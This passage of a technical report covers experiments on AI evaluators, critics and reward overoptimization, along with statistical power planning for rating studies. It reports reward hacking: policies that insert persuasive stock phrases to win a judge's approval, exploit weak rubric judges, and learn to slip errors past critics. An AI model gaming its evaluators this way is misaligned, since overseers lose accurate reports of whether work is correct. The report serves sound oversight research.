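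In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using true labels and solutions from a frozen model. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The researchers don't know whether the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. Because a critic may recognize an error long before it can convince a judge of it, an experiment should record the critic's private verdict as well as the judge's.

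### Adding a few true labels

Methods other than critics can also strengthen an evaluator during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school math problems by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator would say "Yes". In the main experiment, the policy served as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a policy trained on the true answers.

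With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to fill its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the rewards from four different evaluators did not prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrases that most of them accepted.

Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator was shown the true answer on 10% of the training prompts, and declined only slightly when it was shown the answer on 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the labels anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. Using the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" as the reward may also have helped. If a stock phrase raises that probability for a wrong answer from 90% to 99%, the reward increases by about 0.1. If the evaluator can see the true answer and the probability drops to 0.01%, the reward is about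 −9. One labeled prompt then lowers the total reward by almost as much as the phrase raises it on 99 unlabeled ones. If the reward were the probability itself, the phrase would gain about nine times as much on the unlabeled prompts as it lost on the labeled one, so labeling 1% might not be enough.

Nobody has shown that so few labels would suffice on a harder task or with human raters. The cross-over design would still benefit from a third policy, trained against the unassisted evaluator with true labels on a small share of prompts. If this policy matches the one trained with critiques, paying experts for a few labels may be a better use of money than building a critic. The final evaluation must exclude the labeled prompts.

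### Bringing in human raters

In all of these experiments the evaluators were AI models, and some solutions that fool an AI judge would not fool a person. A human rater would probably become suspicious of a solution in which the "judge" announces that it is convinced. But people could easily miss the ordinary arithmetic slips that Wang's judges learned to accept in fluent solutions. We can't tell from the judge's false acceptance rate which kind of error a policy has learned to make.

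Testing this with human raters doesn't require training a new policy. The experimenter saves checkpoints at the start, near peak accuracy and at the end of two training runs, one with a critic and one without. This gives five different checkpoints if both runs begin from the same model. Raters judge a mix of correct and wrong outputs from each checkpoint, with and without critiques, under the same blinding and time limits as in the earlier trials. If they judge 60 outputs per checkpoint in both conditions and spend ten minutes on each verdict, a pilot takes 100 hours of rating time, less than the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues collected. Open-weight models are the practical choice because outsiders can't get checkpoints of the Gemini policy. Rentschler and Roberts ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, but their grade-school problems would be too easy for most raters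 without a tight time limit.

If human raters also accept more errors from the later checkpoints on matched questions, what the policy learned from an AI judge carries over to people. If critiques reduce that increase less for the policy trained with a critic, what it learned about getting errors past the critic carries over too. A flat or falling acceptance rate would show that people resist tricks aimed at an AI judge. That would be weaker evidence, because the policy was never rewarded for fooling people, and one trained on human verdicts might learn different tricks.

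## Fitting overoptimization curves to gold scores

Five checkpoints can show that raters accept more errors late in training than early on, but they are too few to show how steeply the rate of accepted errors rises with optimization, whether it rises faster for larger policies, or what would happen if training went further. An experimenter can answer these questions by measuring many levels of optimization and fitting a curve to the results. The method comes from Gao and colleagues, who fitted curves to average gold scores, and it needs some changes to work with accept-or-reject verdicts.

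### The original experiment

Fitting a curve takes many precise measurements, which would have been very expensive to collect from human raters. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the gold scores. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, they labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-*n* and with reinforcement learning. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

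They then plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like a distance. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes how quickly the score rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimization lowers it. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and the decrease was regular enough to predict the peak score for other proxy sizes. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for all the proxies.

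The curves average over many questions, and results on a single question can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the highest-scored answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this answer above the correct one, so it makes mistakes too.

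The strongest evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is that Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 and found that it still held. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. When they fitted it to data at low divergences, it also held at higher ones, but they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data.

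### Where the score peaks

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is a − 2b × d, so

d = a / (2b), and the score there is a² / (4b).

(A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × log d − b, so

log d = a/b − 1, and the score there is b × d.

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak much harder to locate. With a = 1, raising b from 0.25 to 0.30 moves the best-of-*n* peak from 4 nats to 2.8. The same change moves the reinforcement learning peak from 403 nats to 106. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't describe the first steps of training. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which made the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse.

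The best-of-*n* formula is easy to fit because dividing the gold score by d gives a straight line, R/d = a − b × d. Suppose the gold score is 0.896 at *n* = 16, where d is 1.355, and 0.954 at *n* = 1,000, where d is 2.431. The ratios are 0.661 and 0.392. The ratio falls by 0.269 as d rises by 1.076, so b is 0.25 and a is 1. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or an *n* of about 147 by the KL formula for best-of-*n*. With more than two points, the experimenter would use linear regression.

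### How large *n* has to be

The table compares this fitted curve with another one, R = 1.2 × (1 − e^(−d)), which levels off and never falls.

| *n* | KL (nats) | Curve with a peak | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
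| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.15 |

The gold scores at *n* = 64 and *n* = 256 differ by less than 0.01, although the peak lies between them. An experimenter who stopped at 64 could fit either curve to within about 0.02 and would not know whether quality was about to fall. The score is only 5% below its peak at *n* = 1,000, and 10% below it at about *n* = 2,800.

Under this formula, a 10% fall from the peak always requires about 1.73 times the divergence at the peak. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so observing the fall takes far more samples when the peak comes later. If the peak were at 6 nats, or *n* ≈ 1,100, a 10% fall would require an *n* of about 89,000. The experimenter should therefore run a small pilot to find roughly where the peak is before choosing the range of *n*. If observing the fall would take too many samples, a smaller proxy will move the peak to a smaller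 *n*, though the results then apply to that proxy. Otherwise the experimenter can only report that the score had not clearly fallen by the largest *n* tested.

The experimenter doesn't need new samples for every value of *n*. After drawing N outputs for a question and sorting them from the lowest proxy score to the highest, one can calculate how often each output would win if only *n* of them, chosen at random, had been available. The output in position i wins with probability

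C(i − 1, *n* − 1) / C(N, *n*)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected score at that *n*. Aouad and colleagues used this kind of estimate with 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. But all points on the curve then come from the same outputs, so their errors are related. To get a confidence interval, the experimenter should resample whole questions and refit the curve each time.

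Measuring only the end of training can reverse a comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a policy trained against a specially trained judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the off-the-shelf version of that judge peaked lower but was rated 542 at that step. The specially trained judge was therefore better only for a developer who stopped training at the right time.

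### Policy size

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to exploit the proxy faster, but it did not. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same too. They warn that they tested only two sizes and may have missed a trend.

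In a later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a clear effect of model size. They used three methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 supplied the gold score by comparing each summary with one from the dataset. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest was less prone to decline, and with one of the methods it declined little or not at all.

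This is consistent with the earlier result. In direct alignment the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstand more optimization. The study therefore can't show what happens when a larger policy is optimized against the same evaluator. Testing that requires a fixed evaluator, at least three policy sizes, and an analysis that fits a separate slope for each size.

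### Why the gap between acceptance and correctness can mislead

Gao and colleagues measured exploitation by the gap between proxy and gold scores. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the obvious equivalent is the share of outputs that the evaluator accepts minus the share that are correct. Accepted outputs consist of accepted correct outputs and accepted errors. Correct outputs consist of accepted correct outputs and rejected correct outputs. Subtracting one from the other gives

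acceptance rate − correctness rate = accepted errors − rejected correct outputs

with everything measured as a share of all outputs. The gap can therefore stay at zero while both kinds of mistake grow:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 40% | 40% |
| Correct but rejected | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong but accepted | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong and rejected | 40% | 20% |
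| Acceptance rate minus correctness rate | 0 | 0 |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 50% |

Something similar happened in the human study by Wen and colleagues. If correctness stayed the same, the QuALITY figures for the task-specific reward imply that acceptances of wrong answers grew by 10.8 points and rejections of correct answers by 4.8 points, so the gap grew by only 6 points.

Counting wrong acceptances directly is safer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* did this for a judge that marks answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward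 trend. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% on medical questions and climbed by about 25 points, so here too policy size made little difference.

This share, like the false acceptance rate, can rise simply because correct credits become rarer, so the experimenter should also report the number of wrong credits.

### Fitting false acceptance directly

The false acceptance rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the formulas for gold scores don't suit it. Logistic regression does, because it models the logarithm of the odds, which has no limits. The experimenter takes all outputs that the gold label marks wrong and fits

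log odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁d + β₂s + β₃U + β₄ds + β₅dU + β₆sU + β₇dsU

Here s is the policy's size, counted in doublings above or below the middle size. U is 0 for raters who see critiques and 1 for raters who work alone. Setting U to 0 for the assisted raters makes the most important coefficients easy to read:

| Coefficient | Meaning if positive |
|---|---|
| β₁ | Assisted raters accept more errors as optimization increases |
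| β₂ | Assisted raters accept more errors from larger policies before optimization |
| β₄ | The rise with optimization is steeper for larger policies when raters have critiques |
| β₅ | Acceptance rises faster with optimization when raters work alone |

Assistance falls behind exactly when assisted raters accept a larger share of wrong outputs. β₁ therefore shows whether it falls behind as optimization increases at the middle policy size, and β₂ shows whether it does so as capability increases before optimization. At other policy sizes, the slope with optimization is β₁ + β₄s.

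Reporting only β₅, which compares the two groups of raters, can hide a rise in false acceptances among raters with critiques. In the report's first example, the false acceptance rate rose from 30% to 40% with critiques and from 40% to 60% without them. If those increases occurred between d = 0 and d = 2 for the middle-sized policy, β₁ is 0.22 and β₅ is 0.18. The positive β₅ means that critiques reduced the odds of acceptance by a larger factor at d = 2 than at d = 0, but the positive β₁ means that raters with critiques still accepted wrong answers more often as optimization increased. The fitted model also gives the rates themselves, so the experimenter can report changes in percentage points.

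A positive β₁ doesn't prove that the policy learned new errors. Suppose the assisted evaluator supplies the reward, and training only makes each accepted output e^λ times as likely relative to the rejected ones. Among wrong outputs, the log odds of acceptance then rise by exactly λ. If the evaluator accepted a share p of all outputs at the start, the divergence for small λ is about

KL ≈ p × (1 − p) × λ² / 2

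so d is proportional to λ and the log odds rise in a straight line. When p is 60%, selection alone gives an initial slope of about 2.9. The line later bends upward, because the divergence levels off while the log odds keep rising. The experimenter should therefore check whether adding a d² term improves the fit.

The model also needs a separate baseline for each question and each rater. With a baseline per question, it compares outputs that answer the same question, much as matching does. Best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning need separate regressions because the same divergence means different things for the two methods. Gold-label errors need correcting before fitting because they can also raise β₁.

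### When the evaluator is retrained

Many developers periodically collect new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and the sum is

R = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With k rounds, the peak moves k times further out and becomes k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best gold score. This assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues say this can hold only up to some number of rounds.

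Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. But the gains shrank after the third round, and none of the methods they tried eliminated overoptimization.

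These results do not test the formula directly. The most reliable runs restarted the policy from its original state in every round, so their distances did not accumulate across rounds. Runs that continued from the previous policy match the assumption better, but they did worse because a badly overoptimized policy rarely recovered.

Wolf and colleagues used eight random seeds for nearly every setup and four for one. They pooled the measurements from all seeds, grouped them by divergence and averaged the gold scores in each group. This average can have a shape that no single run has. If the gold score drops suddenly in each of eight runs, but at different divergences, the average declines gradually. Fitting a curve to each run and then comparing the coefficients avoids this problem.

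In a study of false acceptance, retraining changes the evaluator, so each version needs its own curve. It also helps to have the first and last evaluators judge outputs from every round. If the last evaluator catches errors from round one but misses those from round four, retraining has fixed old weaknesses, but the policy now exploits new ones.

### How much the evaluator's training data matters

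Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they found no neat formula for the improvement. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

If optimization amounts to picking the best answer from a large pool whose gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two limits apply to the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. A policy that stays within a divergence of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit determines the maximum gain. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, so going much beyond 12 or 13 nats should bring little further benefit. Adding comparisons raises the first limit slowly, since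 going from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about M with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each number of comparisons, they found the highest gold score at any *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%. Their statistical test could not distinguish the two curves in that case, but it favored √(log M) for the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

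The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range. When they are scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Both fit clearly better than curves based on M or √M, so the safe conclusion is that returns diminish very quickly. The formula describes the height of the peak, not the fall after it, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

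It also leaves out human raters' mistakes, the errors that matter most for false acceptance. In this experiment, as in Gao and colleagues' original one, the gold model supplied the labels, so more comparisons brought the proxy closer to the gold standard. With human labels, a proxy trained on more comparisons also learns to reproduce the raters' mistakes more closely. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture the difference between what labelers choose and what people really want. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect raters' false acceptance rate to fall as M grows, however well it describes the reward model.

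### Comparing formulas and extrapolating

Several formulas often fit the same data about equally well. When Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-*n* formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Each win rate came from 256 prompts and so has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which would make small differences in shape hard to detect.

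A fair comparison tests the candidate formulas on points that weren't used to fit them. The experimenter writes down the formulas in advance, fits them to the measurements below some value of d, and predicts the ones above it. Holding out random points would only test how well each formula interpolates between known points. For accept-or-reject data, the experimenter can score each formula by the average log probability it assigned to the raters' actual verdicts. Testing on new questions as well guards against a formula that fits only the quirks of the original ones.

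The held-out points have to be far enough from the fitted points for the formulas to give clearly different predictions. The two curves in the earlier table are nearly the same up to *n* = 64. If each gold score has a standard error of 0.03, the difference of 0.06 between the curves at *n* = 256 is only two standard errors, while the difference of 0.14 at *n* = 1,000 is more than four. Fitting up to 64 and testing at 1,000 would therefore usually show which curve is better.

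Gao and colleagues' successful prediction went only modestly beyond the data they fitted. It covered 60 times as many samples, but on the scale of the curve, d increased by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The method, the proxies and the gold model also stayed the same. Extrapolation can fail even under those conditions. When they fitted the same formulas to the proxy scores, the predictions for higher divergences were consistently too low.

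A reasonable rule is to extrapolate by no larger a factor in d than the formula has already predicted correctly on held-out points, and only for the same evaluator, task and optimization method. Extrapolating from small policies to much more capable ones breaks this rule. Gao and colleagues also advise caution, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately and the curves may not hold for models that can. If two formulas pass the held-out test but give different predictions for a stronger policy, the experimenter should report both and, if possible, take a measurement where the predictions differ most.

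## How many outputs, raters and training runs are needed

In the running example, a stronger policy raises the false acceptance rate from 40% to 60% for raters working alone and from 30% to 40% for raters with critiques. Chance alone can produce differences this large if raters judge too few wrong outputs. Researchers usually plan for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. With these settings, the experiment would detect a real change of the expected size four times out of five, and would find a change one time in twenty when there is none.

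If all verdicts are independent, each cell of the experiment (one policy judged under one condition) needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (change)²

wrong outputs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. V is the sum of F × (1 − F) over all the false acceptance rates in the comparison. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give this formula for two rates, and it extends directly to four.

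| Question | Change | V | Wrong outputs per cell | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do raters working alone accept more errors? | 40% → 60% | 0.48 | 94 | 2 |
| Do raters with critiques accept more errors? | 30% → 40% | 0.45 | 353 | 2 |
| Does the assistance gain grow? | 10 → 20 points | 0.93 | 730 | 4 |

The rise is half as large among raters with critiques as among raters working alone. Because the formula squares the change, detecting the smaller rise takes almost four times as many wrong outputs. The assistance gain also changes by 10 points, but that change depends on four uncertain rates instead of two, which roughly doubles V.

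With only 94 wrong outputs per cell, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise among unassisted raters, 30% for the rise among assisted raters and 17% for the growth in the gain. Such a small experiment would often show that errors had become harder to spot but give no significant evidence that assistance was falling behind. The study by Wen and colleagues, with roughly 100 shared errors per setting, could reliably detect only rises of about 19 points or more. Assistance falls behind exactly when assisted raters accept a larger share of errors, so the sample size to plan around is 353.

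### From wrong outputs to hours of rating

Collecting 353 wrong outputs takes about 3,530 outputs from a policy that is 90% correct and about 35,300 from one that is 99% correct. Labeling them takes little effort when hidden tests supply the gold labels. If experts needed half an hour per label, 3,530 outputs would take them 1,765 hours.

Raters don't have to judge all of these outputs, but they need to see some correct ones. If half of the outputs they judge are correct, each cell needs 706 ratings, or about 118 hours at ten minutes per rating. The two cells with critiques take 235 hours, and all four cells take 471. Measuring the change in the gain with 80% power would take 973 hours.

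Showing raters the outputs in their natural proportions would take 588 hours per cell for the 90% policy. The even mix is much less work, but raters who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than in practice, where only one output in ten is wrong. The comparison between policies is fair as long as every cell has the same mix, although all the false acceptance rates may be lower than in practice.

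### Verdicts that are not independent

A lenient rater accepts many errors and a strict one few, so 20 verdicts from one rater contain less information than one verdict from each of 20 raters. Rutterford and colleagues describe a standard correction for such clusters, which multiplies the sample size by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of wrong outputs each rater judges, and r is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between raters. When the average false acceptance rate is 40%, an r of 0.1 means individual raters' rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The table shows how many wrong outputs each cell would need, instead of 353, if each rater judged only one policy under one condition.

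| Wrong outputs per rater | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 424 | 494 | 636 |
| 20 | 689 | 1,024 | 1,695 |
| 50 | 1,219 | 2,084 | 3,815 |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intracluster correlations between 0 and 0.20, but they vary widely, so a pilot should measure the value for the actual raters. Adding raters helps more than having each rater judge more outputs. If the correlation is 0.1, ten raters provide no more information than 100 independent verdicts, however many outputs they judge.

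Outputs also cluster by question, since an error that one rater misses on a confusing question may also get past the next. Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on a benchmark of 250 math problems, each given in ten languages. The standard error was 1.88 times as large as it would be for 2,500 unrelated questions, a design effect of about 3.5. The data were scores for a model's answers rather than raters' verdicts, but verdicts on several outputs that answer the same question pose the same problem.

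Sampling more answers per question helps only up to a point, because it cannot remove the variation between questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Having every rater judge every policy

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out the statistical power of experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items. For a trial in which every rater judges both policies but sees each question only once, their result amounts to

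(standard error)² = τ_R² / R + τ_Q² / Q + v / n

where R is the number of raters, Q the number of questions and n the number of wrong outputs judged per policy. The rise in false acceptance from the weaker policy to the stronger one differs between raters with a standard deviation of τ_R and between questions with a standard deviation of τ_Q. The remaining variation in individual verdicts, added up over the two policies, is v.

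A rater's general leniency doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects both policies equally. Suppose 30 raters have false acceptance rates with a standard deviation of 15 points. If 15 of them judge one policy and 15 the other, their leniency adds 5.5 points to the standard error of the difference. If all 30 judge both policies and τ_R is 10 points, differences between raters add only 1.8 points. (Standard errors combine by adding their squares.)

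The formula also shows why more ratings can't make up for too few raters or questions. With ten raters, 40 questions, a τ_R of 10 points and a τ_Q of 20 points, the first two terms alone give a standard error of 4.5 points. Even if the last term were zero, the chance of detecting a 10-point rise would be at most about 61%. Judd and colleagues point out that researchers often neglect the number of items. In one area of psychology, studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

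Giving different raters different questions raises statistical power without adding work. If 30 people each give 15 ratings, the experiment can cover 15 questions or as many as 450. For a study of false acceptance, a practical compromise is to divide the raters into groups, give each group its own set of questions, and have each group judge answers from all the policies.

Averaging each rater's verdicts and then running an ordinary *t*-test ignores the fact that the questions are only a sample of those that could have been chosen, and it can produce far too many false positives. The logistic regression from the previous section should therefore let both the baseline and the effect of policy strength vary between raters and between questions.

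### Training runs

Two training runs with the same recipe and different random seeds can produce policies with different false acceptance rates. An experiment with one run per recipe can show only that raters accept more errors from one policy than from another. To claim that the recipe causes the difference, the experimenter has to repeat the training with each recipe.

Suppose the false acceptance rates of repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one run per policy, the difference between two policies has a standard error of 5 × √2, or about 7 points, no matter how many outputs raters judge. With five runs per policy, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

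Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for the number of clusters per group, which applies here with training runs as the clusters. For the rise from 30% to 40%, it gives:

| Wrong outputs judged per run | Runs per policy | Wrong outputs judged per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 550 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 |
| 353 | 5 | 1,765 |
| Unlimited | 4 | Unlimited |

More runs therefore reduce the amount of rating needed, and the best combination depends on the cost of runs and ratings. With so few runs, the formula slightly underestimates how many are needed, and a common correction is to add one run per policy.

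Comparing a policy before and after training needs fewer runs because every run starts from the same model. Only the trained policy varies between runs, so this variation contributes a standard error of 5 points with one run and 2.2 with five.

Wolf and colleagues say researchers commonly report results from three seeds. If two policies are trained separately, with three runs each and a standard deviation of 5 points across each policy's runs, the 95% confidence interval for their difference extends about 11 points either way. An experiment of this size would usually fail to establish a 10-point rise, even with unlimited ratings.

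Repeating the training doesn't remove the need for many questions. Sida Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that testing different seeds on the same questions leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the benchmark's particular choice of questions. Five runs could agree closely on 40 questions and still give a misleading picture of the task.

### How many policy strengths a slope needs

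Two policy strengths are enough to estimate an average slope, but not to tell a steady rise from a sudden one. Intermediate strengths can reveal the shape, but they make the estimate of the total rise less precise. For ten independent training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the options are:

| Where the runs are | Standard error of the total rise |
|---|---|
| Five at the lowest strength, five at the highest | 3.2 points |
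| Four at the lowest, two in the middle, four at the highest | 3.5 points |
| Two at each of five evenly spaced strengths | 4.5 points |

Putting two runs at a middle strength reduces precision only slightly, so three strengths is a sensible minimum. But with only two runs there, the experiment would reliably detect a bend only if the middle result were at least about 11 points above or below the straight line. Describing the curve's shape in detail takes five or more strengths and more runs at each.

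This table applies when strength is varied by policy size, since each size needs its own training runs. When strength is varied by training steps, a single run passes through every strength, so extra checkpoints need more ratings but no more runs. However, checkpoints from the same run are not independent and together count as one run, because an unusual behavior that appears at step 100 will probably still be there at step 200. The experimenter should therefore estimate a slope for each run and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between those slopes.

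### Simulating the experiment

Simple formulas don't cover a design with raters, questions, training runs and a logistic regression all at once. Simulation does, and Recchia and colleagues used it to choose their 106 participants. The method is to invent data with a known effect, analyze them exactly as planned and count how often the analysis finds the effect:

1. Choose the true false acceptance rates and convert them to log odds. In the running example, 30%, 40% and 60% become −0.85, −0.41 and 0.41.
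2. Give every simulated rater, question and training run a random adjustment to its log odds. Near a rate of 40%, standard deviations of 0.6 for raters and 0.2 for runs correspond to the 15 and 5 points used above. Add further random adjustments so that raters and questions also differ in how they respond to stronger policies and to critiques.
3. Assign outputs to raters by the same rules as in the real trial, including the limit of one output per question for each rater. Turn each output's log odds into a probability and draw a random verdict.
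4. Fit the planned regression and record whether the confidence interval for the rise among assisted raters excludes zero.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of repetitions that detect the rise is the power, accurate to within about 2.5 points.

The experimenter should also run the simulation with no true rise. If the analysis still reports a rise in much more than 5% of repetitions, it leaves out some source of variation. Including dropouts, unequal workloads and a few unusable verdicts in the simulation makes the answer more realistic.

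Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, drew samples of 40 participants and 40 words from a reaction-time study with 1,020 participants and 420 words. Experiments simulated from these samples had an average power of only 41%. A formula-based calculator had overestimated power for these data. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, but that number is for small differences in reaction time and doesn't apply to accept-or-reject verdicts.

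The result is only as accurate as the assumed variation. A pilot with five raters gives a very rough estimate of how much raters differ, so it makes sense to also simulate a case where they differ more and choose a sample size that is large enough for it.

### A staged budget

AI evaluators can judge outputs from the whole grid of policies before human raters judge any. Suppose the grid has three policy sizes with five training runs each, and each run is saved at the start and at four later steps. Runs of the same size share a starting model, so there are 63 different checkpoints. Judging 500 wrong outputs from each checkpoint, with and without critiques, takes 63,000 verdicts. At 10 minutes per verdict, human raters would need 10,500 hours.

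Experimenters can make these AI results much more precise by comparing policies on the same questions and averaging several outputs per question. In Sida Wang's example with 164 programming problems, doing both reduced the smallest significant difference in accuracy between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements the clustered standard errors and power calculations that Miller describes.

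The AI stage is also a good time to test the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests its method by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and by checking that the method detects known changes. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half as large as it should be, a supposed 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

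Human raters then judge a few points on the grid, chosen by a rule written down beforehand. The most useful pair to compare is usually the starting model and one late checkpoint of the same size. Raters should judge outputs from all five runs at that checkpoint, because picking only the run that fooled the AI evaluator most often would exaggerate the effect.

How many ratings does this comparison need? Detecting a 10-point rise with 80% power requires a standard error of 10 / 2.8, or 3.57 points. Its square, 12.7, is the total that all sources of variation can use up:

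| Source | Assumption | Squared points |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Standard deviation of 5 points, five trained runs | 25 / 5 = 5.0 |
| Raters | The rise differs by 10 points, 60 raters | 100 / 60 = 1.7 |
| Questions | The rise differs by 20 points, 300 questions | 400 / 300 = 1.3 |
| Individual verdicts | What is left | 4.7 |

If the remaining variation in verdicts, v, is 4,000 squared points, each policy needs 4,000 / 4.7, or about 840, wrong outputs. Including an equal number of correct outputs, raters with critiques must give 3,360 ratings, which takes 560 hours, or a little over nine hours for each of the 60 raters. The total is more than twice the 235 hours calculated assuming independence.

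Raters without critiques need to judge far fewer outputs, because the rate at which they accept wrong ones is expected to rise by 20 points. About 100 wrong outputs per policy are enough, which adds 67 hours. This would show whether the errors had become harder to spot, but it would give only an imprecise estimate of the change in the assistance gain.

AI verdicts can also reduce the number of human ratings needed. The experimenter measures how human and AI verdicts differ on outputs that both have judged, then uses that difference to adjust the AI evaluator's rate on a much larger set. If the two kinds of verdict have a correlation of 0.5 on wrong outputs, the adjustment removes about a quarter of the variance that comes from individual verdicts. It doesn't reduce the number of runs, raters or questions needed.

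The plan also needs a stopping rule. If there is no real change, an experimenter who tests the results after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant one will still report a change about 14% of the time, not 5%. The simplest rule is to collect the planned number of ratings and test once. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the experimenter can schedule one extra test at the halfway point, requiring a p-value below about 0.005 for that test and below 0.048 for the final one.

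Raters may turn out to differ more than expected halfway through the experiment. Increasing the sample size for that reason is safe if whoever decides sees only the overall variation and not the difference between policies.

### Null results

Suppose the false acceptance rate among raters with critiques rises from 30% to 33%, with 353 wrong outputs per policy. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to +10 points even if all verdicts are independent. The experiment has not shown that assistance keeps pace, because its results are compatible with a rise nearly as large as the one it was designed to detect.

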